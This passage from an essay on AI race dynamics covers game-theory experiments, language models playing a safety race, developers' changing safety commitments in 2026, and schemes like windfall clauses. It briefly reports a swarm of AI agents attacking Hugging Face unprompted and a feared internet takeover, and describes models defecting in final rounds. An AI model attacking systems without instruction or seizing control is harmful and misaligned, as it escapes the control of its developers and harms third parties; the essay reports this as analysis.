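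Dal Bó also used two sets of payoffs to see whether people respond to the threshold for cooperation, (T − R)/(T − P). The threshold was 0.54 (35/65) with one set and 0.45 (25/55) with the other. When the chance of another round was one half, joint cooperation could be an equilibrium only with the lower threshold. Both players cooperated in 19 percent of rounds with the lower threshold and 3 percent with the higher one. In theory, players facing the higher threshold could still have taken turns defecting, but they rarely did. They averaged 13 on a scale where perfect turn-taking scores 100.

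People respond to the chance of another round, but many still defect even when cooperation is an equilibrium. With a three-quarters chance of continuing, players cooperated in only 38 percent of their choices. Dal Bó cites another experiment, by John Duffy and Jack Ochs, in which each round had only a 10 percent chance of being the last, and players cooperated 55 percent of the time.

In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011) had each participant play between 23 and 77 games that ended at random. When cooperation could not be an equilibrium, it fell to low levels as the players gained experience. In *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel asked players what they expected their partners to do. The answers were mostly accurate, and the players foresaw that behavior would develop differently under known and random endings.

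### How quickly does cooperation unravel?

If people learn backward induction by playing, defection should start earlier each time they repeat a game of known length. In early experiments, Reinhard Selten and Rolf Stoecker found that it did, while Andreoni and Miller found that it started later with experience. *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) reanalyses the data from five earlier experiments with 340 players and reports a new one run at New York University.

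They found two changes happening at once. Beginners often switch back and forth between cooperating and defecting. With practice, they settle on a plan to cooperate until a certain round, or until the other player defects, and then to defect for the rest of the game. This removes stray early defections, so cooperation in the first rounds can rise. But a player still does better by defecting one round before the other player, so players gradually plan to defect earlier. Whether cooperation seems to grow or shrink depends on which change is faster.

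In the new experiment, students played 20 or 30 games of either four or eight rounds. Cooperation lasted best in the eight-round games with the smaller temptation to defect. First-round cooperation in those games rose to nearly 90 percent and stayed there, even as cooperation in the last rounds declined. Across all the eight-round games, cooperation dropped off after round 6 at the beginning of a session and after round 4 or 5 at the end, so up to 30 games of practice made the breakdown come only one or two rounds earlier. Embrey and colleagues also simulated much longer experience and found that, under favourable conditions, cooperation would keep declining but might not disappear.

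Players cooperated more in the first round of longer games. A natural explanation is that people find it hard to reason back through many rounds. Embrey and colleagues tested this against another explanation, that a longer game makes cooperation more valuable. They measured how confident a player must be in their partner before grim trigger is a better plan than defecting from the start.

With the developers' payoffs and five rounds, grim trigger earns A a total of 15 if B also follows it and 4 if B races throughout. Racing throughout earns A 9 if B follows grim trigger and 5 if B races too. So A does better with grim trigger if it thinks there is more than about a 14 percent chance that B will follow it. That threshold is about 33 percent in a three-round game and 6 percent in a ten-round game. It also depends on S, the payoff to a restrained developer whose rival races, so the fear of being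 the only one to slow down is an obstacle to starting cooperation.

To separate the two explanations, the experiment included a four-round game with a small temptation and an eight-round game with a large one. Both required the same confidence, about 42 percent. If long chains of reasoning protected cooperation, people should have cooperated more in the eight-round game. But first-round cooperation was about the same in both, mostly between 40 and 60 percent. People seem to cooperate in longer games because they have more to gain, and that reason weakens as the end gets closer. In the two-round games in earlier experiments, hardly anyone cooperated even in the first round.

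This measure of confidence compares only two plans. It leaves out the plan of holding back for most of the game and racing at the end, which would become much more attractive if the last round carried a large prize.

Andrew Mao and his co-authors followed players for far longer in an experiment published in 2017. Over 20 weekdays, 94 people played up to 400 ten-round games each. The first defection in a game came progressively earlier for about a week, then stopped shifting. About 40 percent of the players avoided defecting first even when it cost them a significant amount, and the paper's learning model suggests that a large enough minority of such players can stop the unraveling permanently. These players resemble the committed reciprocators in the reputation model of Kreps and colleagues. If 40 percent of AI developers were like them, developers in that model would always cooperate while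 more than 17 rounds remained. But people's willingness to give up small sums to keep cooperating is weak evidence of how many governments would give up a decisive advantage.

In all of these experiments, defection is concentrated near a known end and spreads to earlier rounds slowly, as people repeat the whole game. An AI race may happen only once, so its participants couldn't learn from repetition, which should help restraint in the early rounds. They could still learn to defect early from game theory, or from advisers who know it. Slow unraveling is also less reassuring when a game is short. If cooperation breaks down three rounds before the end of an eight-round game, the players have still cooperated for five rounds. If only three or four generations of AI models remain before somebody wins, the same breakdown would leave at most one generation of cooperation.

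### Experts and higher stakes

Students may be bad at backward induction. The centipede game tests this well, because backward induction predicts that the first player will stop at once. When Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey had people play it for money in 1992, the first player did so in only 37 of 662 games. Both players continued to the end in only 23. The rest ended somewhere in between, and players became more likely to stop as the pile of money grew. McKelvey and Palfrey could explain the results by assuming that about 5 percent of players were altruists who always continued. The chance of meeting one gives everybody else a reason to continue for a while.

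Chess players are used to reasoning backwards, but experiments with them have given conflicting results. Ignacio Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij reported in 2009 that every grandmaster in their experiment stopped at the first opportunity. When Steven Levitt, John List and Sally Sadoff tried the game with 16 grandmasters, none of them did. Many of the chess players in the second experiment reasoned backwards correctly in a simple counting game, so a lack of skill probably doesn't explain why they continued. They may have expected their opponents to continue too, in which case it was sensible to do the same.

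The small stakes are a more serious weakness. In Dal Bó's experiment, a player who defected against a cooperating partner gained 12.5 or 17.5 cents. People may cooperate when they could gain so little by defecting, and still defect when a lot of money is involved. When McKelvey and Palfrey quadrupled the payoffs in some sessions, the share of first players who stopped at once rose from 7 to 15 percent. In a later experiment with three players, larger payoffs also brought behavior closer to the equilibrium as people gained experience. These results suggest that the usual experiments underestimate how much people would defect for a decisive advantage, though even the larger payments were tiny by comparison.

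Other features of the experiments probably made cooperation harder for the players than it would be for AI developers. The players were usually strangers who couldn't talk to each other, sign agreements or inspect each other's work. They also couldn't tell whether a partner had a reputation to protect outside the laboratory. Developers know who their rivals are and can negotiate with them for years.

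None of the prisoner's dilemma experiments described so far made the last round more valuable than the others, so they omit the main feature of a race for a decisive advantage.

### A race with a prize for the leader

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, added a large prize at the end. The 340 participants who completed the experiment, all recruited online, played in pairs as two companies in a technological race. In every round, each player chose between Safe development, which moved their company forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, so races lasted nine rounds on average. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who were level split the prize.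 A single round paid at most 2.4 points.

Unsafe choices also raised the risk of a setback, which would make a player lose everything it had earned in the race. Only a player that won or tied could suffer a setback. The risk was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. The paper's formulas give the following average earnings for players who always make the same choice. The last column shows what the participants did from the second round on.

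| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | One always Unsafe, the other always Safe | Actual share of Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 each | 61 each | 109 and 5 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 each | 27 each | 49 and 5 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 each | 7 each | 12 and 5 | 56% |

With a maximum risk of 60 or 90 percent, the choice between always Safe and always Unsafe is a coordination game. Both players do far better if both are safe, and neither gains by always being unsafe while the other is safe. Participants still chose Unsafe more than half the time. Fernández Domingos and Han predicted before the experiment that people would be more careful at 90 percent than at 60, but they found no difference. Participants' attitudes to risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, didn't predict their behavior either.

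One possible reason is that a small breach could win the prize. In a nine-round race against a rival who was always Safe, a player who chose Unsafe once would finish half a step ahead. Even if the maximum risk of a setback was 90 percent, that player's risk would be only 10 percent, and it could expect about 99 points instead of 59. Unlike in the model by Abraham and colleagues, a head start lasted until the end, so each player had good reason to worry about even a slight lead.

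A cautious player could respond by starting Safe and then copying its rival. In the paper's evolutionary model, this strategy takes over when the maximum risk is 90 percent, and Unsafe play almost disappears if players reliably imitate whichever strategy earns more. The participants played Unsafe far more often than that, and the model matched their behavior best when Fernández Domingos and Han allowed for a lot of random choice.

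The rival's previous move was the best predictor of a participant's choice. The odds that a participant would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. This fits the idea that restraint lasts only while each side sees the other holding back, and that one side's decision to race can quickly spread.

The experiment provides weaker evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that fear of falling behind drives races, than for the effect of the rival's last move, though the claim may well be true. When both players had just chosen Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were noticeably higher for each step it was behind. That result is barely statistically significant, and it is no longer significant when the analysis leaves out players' first-round choices. When a player had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates point the other way, with leaders slightly more likely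 than followers to choose Unsafe again. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns after the planned comparisons had found nothing, and they warn against treating them as cause and effect.

The experiment also differs from a decisive stage in two ways. All the groups had the same random ending, so the experiment can't show whether people race more as an end comes closer. Only winners could suffer a setback, so a player could avoid the danger by staying behind, whereas a developer that lost control of a dangerous AI system could harm its rivals as much as itself.

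### Language models in the same race

Companies already use language models as agents that negotiate and make purchases for them. If developers or governments came to rely on such agents in their dealings with each other, the way the models play these games could matter directly. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven models play the same race, with the same payoffs and the same random ending. Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices varied enormously:

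| Player | Share of Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Human participants | 56% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% |

Players with similar averages can behave very differently. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10 percent and almost never when it was 90 percent, so it responded to risk far more sharply than people did. The rival's previous move was the best predictor of Claude Sonnet 5's choices, as it was for the human participants. GPT-5-nano's choices depended more on whether it was ahead or behind. When Pham and colleagues sorted all the races into eleven common patterns of play, people showed all eleven, while most models kept to a few.

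Instructions could greatly change a model's behavior. In some races, the prompt also described the company's executive, with descriptions ranging from very cautious to very willing to take risks. Among the models tested at all levels of caution, switching from the most cautious description to the most risk-taking one raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. A developer that wanted to race could therefore easily get a cautious model to play aggressively. The choices in the table show how the models play without such a description, and don't reveal a fixed preference for safety.

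It's also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues ran their main test of understanding on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but correctly updated the state of the race in only 22 percent of cases and worked out expected payoffs in 17 percent. Larger models may do much better, but this result shows that an agent can give a sensible-looking answer in every round while losing track of who is ahead.

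### Language models when the last round is known

The race had a random ending, so neither people nor models could save their defection for a known last round. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers in 38 games, most of which lasted ten rounds. The prompt stated the number of rounds and listed everything that had happened so far. In the cooperation games, which included several versions of the prisoner's dilemma, three very different patterns appeared:

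| Model | Cooperation in round 1 | Cooperation in round 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | at least 99% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | under 3% | under 3% |

People usually cooperate 10 to 20 percent of the time in the last round of such games, according to Affonso. GPT-5 Nano behaved as backward induction predicts in every round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round 9 but never in round 10, much like a self-interested player in the reputation model. This pattern is the most worrying for a rival, who could not have predicted from the first nine rounds that cooperation would stop in the tenth.

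Claude Opus 4.6 and two related models kept cooperating in more than half of last rounds. Even then, they mentioned fairness and mutual benefit in their written reasoning, which might mean they had learned to treat cooperation as worthwhile in itself. Affonso points out that they may instead not have applied backward induction.

The fall from 99 to 57 percent may also have little to do with the end of the game. The leading models in the study played against fixed strategies, not each other, and some of those strategies defected often or always. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93 percent of the time after an opponent had cooperated and 4.5 percent of the time after it had defected. If about six in ten opponents had cooperated in round 9, those rates alone would produce about 57 percent cooperation in round 10. The model may therefore have treated the last round like any other, and would have cooperated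 more often against a consistently cooperative rival. Each leading model played each combination of game and opponent only once, so the exact figures are uncertain.

A model's successor may behave quite differently. Cooperation fell from 50 percent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano among OpenAI's smaller models, while it rose from 8 to 57 percent over a few generations of Google's Flash models. By late 2026, newer models had replaced the leading ones in these tests. If a rival learned to trust one version of a company's negotiating agent, an update could make that trust misplaced even if the company's intentions had not changed. The models also played a familiar textbook game only for points, so their behavior may not carry over to a negotiation about AI itself.

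### Role-playing the final stage

Role-playing exercises give players many more choices than laboratory games, which usually allow only two moves. In Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise that began in 2018, players act as governments and AI companies, such as the United States, China, Microsoft and Baidu, all trying to build radically transformative AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what three experienced facilitators saw in 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours of play.

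In the games, the companies usually ended up racing each other. They stressed safety to governments but often neglected it in private. Companies tended to side with their own governments. Agreements to slow down usually came only after a government had stepped in, and deception was common even then. Theft of AI models or the methods behind them was one of the most common events. Good outcomes almost always required cooperation between players who had strong reasons to compete.

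Two of the recurring patterns bear on whether there would be a last round. Several teams often reached transformative AI at about the same time, so no single winner emerged. In other games, the losing side used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI, acting while it still had the power to punish. A leader that expected this would have less to gain from racing, which might help an agreement hold. But the threat could also lead to war shortly before the end, much as RAND's model with preemptive strikes suggests.

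The facilitators' account is limited evidence. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report recurring patterns without a comparison group, so they can't show what caused the patterns. The exercise was also meant to teach players about the dangers of advanced AI, and its rules put them in a race from the start. It can reveal moves that simple models leave out, such as theft and military force, but not how likely those moves are. Someone playing a president loses nothing by starting a war, so the exercise may well exaggerate how readily a real government would start one.

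## Have AI developers' promises weakened as the stakes rose?

The players in these experiments risked a few dollars, or nothing. AI developers have promised restraint in a race whose stakes they themselves call enormous, and since 2018 they have written such promises down, revised them and sometimes dropped them. If cooperation is unraveling, their record should show three signs:

1. Developers give up promises about the final stage before it arrives, because they foresee that nobody will keep them.
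2. They add exit clauses that depend on what rivals do.
3. Those who expect the end sooner break away earlier.

The second sign is ambiguous because strategies that can sustain cooperation, such as grim trigger and tit-for-tat, also depend on the rival's conduct. It points to unraveling only if no rival has breached yet and a developer loosens its promise because it expects a breach later.

Other causes could produce the same record. A company under ordinary commercial pressure may drop costly promises even if it expects competition to continue indefinitely. New evidence about the risks can justify looser or stricter promises. Political changes can end the hope that a law will soon bind other developers.

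Public appeals for restraint are even harder to interpret. In a coordination game, a developer that offers to slow down if others do can mean it, but the offer may also be what game theorists call cheap talk, a statement that has no direct consequences for the speaker and binds nobody. A developer in a prisoner's dilemma would cheat on an agreement at the first opportunity, yet even it should welcome a law that stopped everyone from racing, because it prefers joint restraint to joint racing. So a developer's call for regulation doesn't show which of the two games it is in.

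### OpenAI's promise to step aside

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI wrote that it feared late-stage AGI development could become a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions. It said that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

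This promise covered the final stage, where backward induction starts. If a careful rival believed the promise, it had no need to cut corners to finish ahead of OpenAI. But OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements, presumably including which projects counted as value-aligned.

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* later cited the clause as one way the company had tried to align its incentives with a good outcome. The principles OpenAI published in April 2026 no longer include the promise (Euronews, 2026). By early September, OpenAI's leaders were openly talking about the arrival of AGI, according to *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026). If the leaders were right, the two-year window was already open in April, and OpenAI dropped the promise when it might have applied.

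That fits the first sign of unraveling, but there may be other reasons for it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that month that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that makes people do crazy things, and that the answer is to share the technology so that nobody has the ring. A promise to help one project finish first is hard to reconcile with sharing the technology. The promise also assumed a clear front-runner, but several companies were close together in 2026. And a company that depends on investors can't easily promise to stop competing.

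### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made its best-known promise in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023. It said it would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a review by the research organisation GovAI. The pause did not depend on what other developers did.

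On February 24, 2026, the company replaced this commitment. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic no longer commits to following the recommendations alone. An appendix sets out what it will do in three situations. The last row of this table follows from what the other three leave out:

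| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will soon, and clearly no competitor is about to have one | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead |
| All competitors with such models, or about to have them, have strong safeguards | To match or exceed their safeguards, and delay until it can |
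| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| Competitors are close, and at least one has weak safeguards | No specific promise to delay |

The last situation matters most in a race and is perhaps the most likely. Leads among American developers lasted only weeks in the autumn of 2026, so Anthropic could rarely claim a significant lead. The second promise requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor, and a single secretive company could withhold the evidence about itself.

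The second promise applies to models that can compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. If METR was right that Anthropic was already progressing at about twice its historical rate, such models may already exist. In a prisoner's dilemma, a developer this close to the end would race even against restrained rivals. So Anthropic is either describing a coordination game or making a promise it doesn't expect to have to keep.

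Anthropic's main reason for the change was what it called a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. This is the closest thing in the record to backward induction, because Anthropic changed its promise in anticipation of a breach rather than waiting for one, as a developer following grim trigger would.

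Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons unrelated to a last round. It said its capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory studies took so much time that more powerful models were available before they ended. Political priorities had moved towards competitiveness and growth. Some of the stricter safeguards might also be impossible for one company, such as the top level of the five-level security scale, which RAND considered unattainable at the time without help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have kept the old structure by defining the higher levels loosely enough to comply easily, but thought that this would defeat the purpose.

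An Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders thought that Anthropic had broken its word. Some concluded that no developer's safety commitments were worth anything, and Mowshowitz asked why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic couldn't. Anthropic had credited its original policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones, so removing the promise could set an example too. The change also showed that a company's leaders can rewrite their own safety rules.

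### The calls to slow down

As unconditional promises disappeared, conditional offers became more common. At Davos in January 2026, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind said they would support a slower pace if others joined. According to Semafor, both suggested around that time that no company could slow down without help from regulators.

In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI research. The statement requested the ability to slow down but committed nobody to using it. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because he thought it would help create common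 knowledge that coordination might be needed. In a coordination game, developers would also need to know that the others were willing to hold back.

On September 12, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for an actual slowdown for two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mostly because it was helping to build its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. Amodei worried that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He wrote that a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. He therefore attributes his call for a slowdown to new evidence about risk, and the timing supports this explanation.

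He proposed three steps:

1. Every leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government support where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, which would help others check whether it was keeping an agreement.

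Within nine hours, the four biggest developers had all endorsed a slower pace, Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). Altman said that OpenAI would admit evaluators too, and that it didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to address safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

Connor Martin, a national security specialist interviewed for the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, thought the companies saw their situation as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither would slow down without assurance that the other wouldn't take advantage. That description fits a coordination game better, because in a prisoner's dilemma played only once, a company would still gain by racing even if it were sure the other would slow down.

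The companies renewed their appeals on November 30. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the most advanced models. According to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), he suggested that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one, and that the government have the power to block training or releases. He still rejected a full pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

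On the same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The limits would change over time, and Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, thought this amounted to having no limits. Google DeepMind's co-founder, Demis Hassabis, backed the British prime minister's call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI.

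### Washington's answer

The Trump administration was unconvinced. Curi and colleagues reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that "we can't pause" because China wouldn't. He added that if China pulled ahead, "then nothing else matters".

These are two different arguments. If the United States is certain that China will race, racing can be its best reply even in a coordination game, but inspections or a credible agreement could change that belief. If nothing matters except being ahead, no shared danger can outweigh the prize, and the United States should race even if China has stopped. Amodei disputed this second argument, saying that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up relatively little strategic advantage and might make AI much safer.

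On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord at the White House. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that it leaves enforcement to the companies. The signatories endorsed four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Amodei called the accord only a start, while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

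*Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reports that by late October, officials in Washington were losing patience with the warnings and saw AI leaders as a political liability. Sacks dismissed the November proposals as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford and small ones can't. Safety advocates reply that small models can be dangerous too, especially if anyone can download and alter them. As of December 2, eleven weeks after Amodei's first appeal, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement. The government has taken one small step towards coordination abroad, a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

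### What did the developers give up?

Actions that require a sacrifice are better evidence than appeals. OpenAI paused parts of its work on its most advanced models after the Hugging Face attack, and Altman postponed the company's stock market listing, citing safety. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect its models from theft and improve their alignment. Amodei called this delay very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead.

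Anthropic will also experiment with a 14-day wait between training each model that advances the frontier and using it to develop better ones. The shortest wait Amodei wants the law to require is more than four times as long. The difference gives a rough idea of how much more restraint he would accept if his rivals had to match it.

So the appeals weren't entirely empty, but the companies also kept pursuing their commercial plans. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra three days before its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at maximum speed for much longer. OpenAI also launched a range of more autonomous products on the day it signed the accord. Anthropic went public less than two weeks before Amodei's November essay. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, noted that technology companies have long paid lobbyists to oppose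 what they support in public. His remark is a reason to check what AI companies' lobbyists do, though it isn't evidence about any particular bill.

Restraint could also serve the company that proposes it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected that Anthropic was winning the race whose pace it wanted to help set. If every company obeys the same speed limit, they tend to stay in the same order, so the leader has the most to gain. Amodei's "race to the top" strategy also works best for the leader, because other companies copy a leader's safety practices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replied that racing for the lead makes rivals race too, and that Anthropic could set an example from second place. Amodei agrees that it could, but less effectively.

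### Unraveling, coordination or cheap talk?

The first half of the record looks more like unraveling than the second half does. Two developers dropped promises about a late stage of development before they had to carry them out, and one did so because of how it expected its rivals to act. But commercial pressure and politics could explain both changes, even if neither developer was reasoning backward from a last round. There is little evidence that the developers who expected the final stage soonest were the first to stop cooperating. Anthropic, which had publicly warned of rapid progress, withdrew its promise to pause in February and then led the calls for a slowdown in September.

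Simple unraveling also predicts that appeals and small sacrifices should become rarer as the end approaches, but they became more common in 2026. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because in the reputation model of Kreps and colleagues even a purely self-interested developer behaves well until little time is left. A six-week delay is also a small sacrifice compared with giving up a decisive advantage.

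The American companies are probably best described as players in a coordination game with too little trust. They have replaced promises to act alone with offers to act together, and what they have done alone is modest. A prisoner's dilemma in which every company wants a law fits almost as well. If the companies could verify each other's restraint but had no law to enforce it, they would hold back in a coordination game but not in a prisoner's dilemma. So far they have had neither verification nor a law, so this difference hasn't been tested. Their failure to slow down together doesn't prove they are insincere, since antitrust law may prevent some of the agreements they would need.

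The American government's position is closer to a prisoner's dilemma, at least if Bessent meant that losing to China would matter more than any shared danger. That limits what trust among the companies can achieve. In his plan, Amodei assumes the companies can slow down without losing America's lead over China, so even companies that trusted each other completely might speed up again if that lead began to shrink.

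## What arrangements could keep cooperation from unraveling?

Even when developers don't trust each other, an arrangement can support restraint by changing what a developer gains by racing or how soon its rivals can respond. The last round is the hardest test for any arrangement because unraveling starts there.

The model by Abraham and colleagues shows how much an arrangement has to achieve. Suppose AGI is about to arrive, the gap between winning and losing is 100, and each country bears a cost of 5 if any country races. As before, racing alone raises a country's chance of winning by an amount worth 30. Subtracting the cost of 5 leaves it 25 better off than if every country had held back. An arrangement must remove that gain of 25 before AGI arrives, or take it back later from a country that may be too strong to punish.

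### Promising to share the winnings

One way to shrink the prize is to promise most of it to others in advance. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes that AI companies bind themselves to donate a large part of their profits if those profits ever reach an extraordinary level, such as 1 percent of world output (more than a trillion dollars a year). It argues that American corporate law allows such a promise because a windfall is unlikely, so the promise costs shareholders little when the company makes it.

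O'Keefe and colleagues were mainly concerned with inequality and lost jobs. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) showed that the promise could also make a race safer. It used an earlier model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, in which safety slows a developer down and the fastest one wins. The winner's level of safety, s, is also the chance of avoiding a disaster. A developer gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if its rival does, and 0 after a disaster.

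Suppose the leader has safety level s and is ahead by Δ. To overtake it, the follower would have to cut its own safety to s − Δ. Its expected payoff would then be s − Δ, compared with (1 − e)s if it stayed behind, so overtaking isn't worthwhile as long as s is at most Δ/e. The leader can therefore choose a safety level as high as Δ/e without being overtaken. A promise to share the prize lowers e by making losing less bad, so the follower has less reason to cut safety and the leader can be more careful.

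With a Δ of 0.2 and an e of 0.5, and if each developer values a donated dollar at 60 percent of one it keeps, the formulas give these results:

| Share of the prize pledged | Chance of avoiding disaster | Leader's expected payoff | Follower's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 64% | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| 71% | 100% | 0.71 | 0.57 |

Even the leader gains by giving away most of the prize, because sharing makes the leader much more likely to get any prize at all. Bova and colleagues suggest a contract that takes effect only once every competitor has joined, so that companies don't wait for others to sign first. They also found that companies would rarely want to leave after learning who was ahead.

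But that finding concerns changes of mind during the race. A company that has already won safely has fully benefited from its rivals' caution, and keeping its promise only costs it money. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a winner might gain enough power to disrupt legal proceedings and break its promise. In the example with a gap of 100, even a promise to split everything equally would support restraint in the last round only if each country were at least 83 percent sure that the winner would keep that promise.

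The forum post *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* argues that if the winning company's CEO can choose which causes receive the money, winning brings enormous personal influence, and rivals who disagree with that CEO's politics have more reason to race. The post suggests naming the beneficiaries in advance, ideally the same ones for every company. That would help with rivalry over money, but a government may want to win for military power, which a windfall clause can't redistribute.

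A joint project could share control as well as profits. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) lists a public-private partnership between the United States and its allies as one of four possible institutions for governing advanced AI. The partners would have less reason to race each other, but China would still be outside. A project that included both the United States and China would remove the main rivalry, as long as no member could run the finished system alone. If a member could copy the model and leave, members would compete to steal AGI instead of competing to build it.

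### Trading knowledge for restraint

A leader could also give its rival something in exchange for staying out of the race. In *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), the leader shares knowledge. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use civilian nuclear technology and checks that they aren't building bombs.

In this draft paper's model, two states can do research in every period. Each discovery brings immediate benefits and might be transformative AI, which ends the race. Research sometimes causes accidents that hurt both states. Under the proposed deal, the state that is behind does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the other state one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. If either state breaks the deal, both race from then on.

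The leader gets a guaranteed victory and fewer accidents, and the laggard gets tested technology without paying for research. The laggard can still resume the race from the same distance behind, which gives the leader a reason to keep sharing its technology.

Cash would not always achieve this. Stafford and Trager find that a deal based on cash payments can unravel when discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is still far off. The gap would widen until the laggard was too far behind to threaten a race, and the leader would then stop paying. The laggard would foresee this and start racing while it still had a chance. The leader would foresee that too, so the deal would fail from the start.

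In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, the deal works only if the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. If it is one behind, it would rather try to win, and if it is three or more behind, the leader isn't worried enough to share. When they reduce the penalty for losing from 4 to 1 per period, the leader won't share at any gap, because it has less to fear from a race. A promise to share the winnings could therefore undermine this kind of deal, even though it makes other kinds of restraint easier.

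The deal doesn't always require good monitoring. The laggard could do research in secret, but it would have to pay for the work, and an accident could expose it. For some payoffs, cheating isn't worthwhile even if the leader can't detect it. If the laggard can't see when the leader makes discoveries, the leader can instead share them on a fixed schedule, though a run of bad luck might leave it with nothing to share and end the deal.

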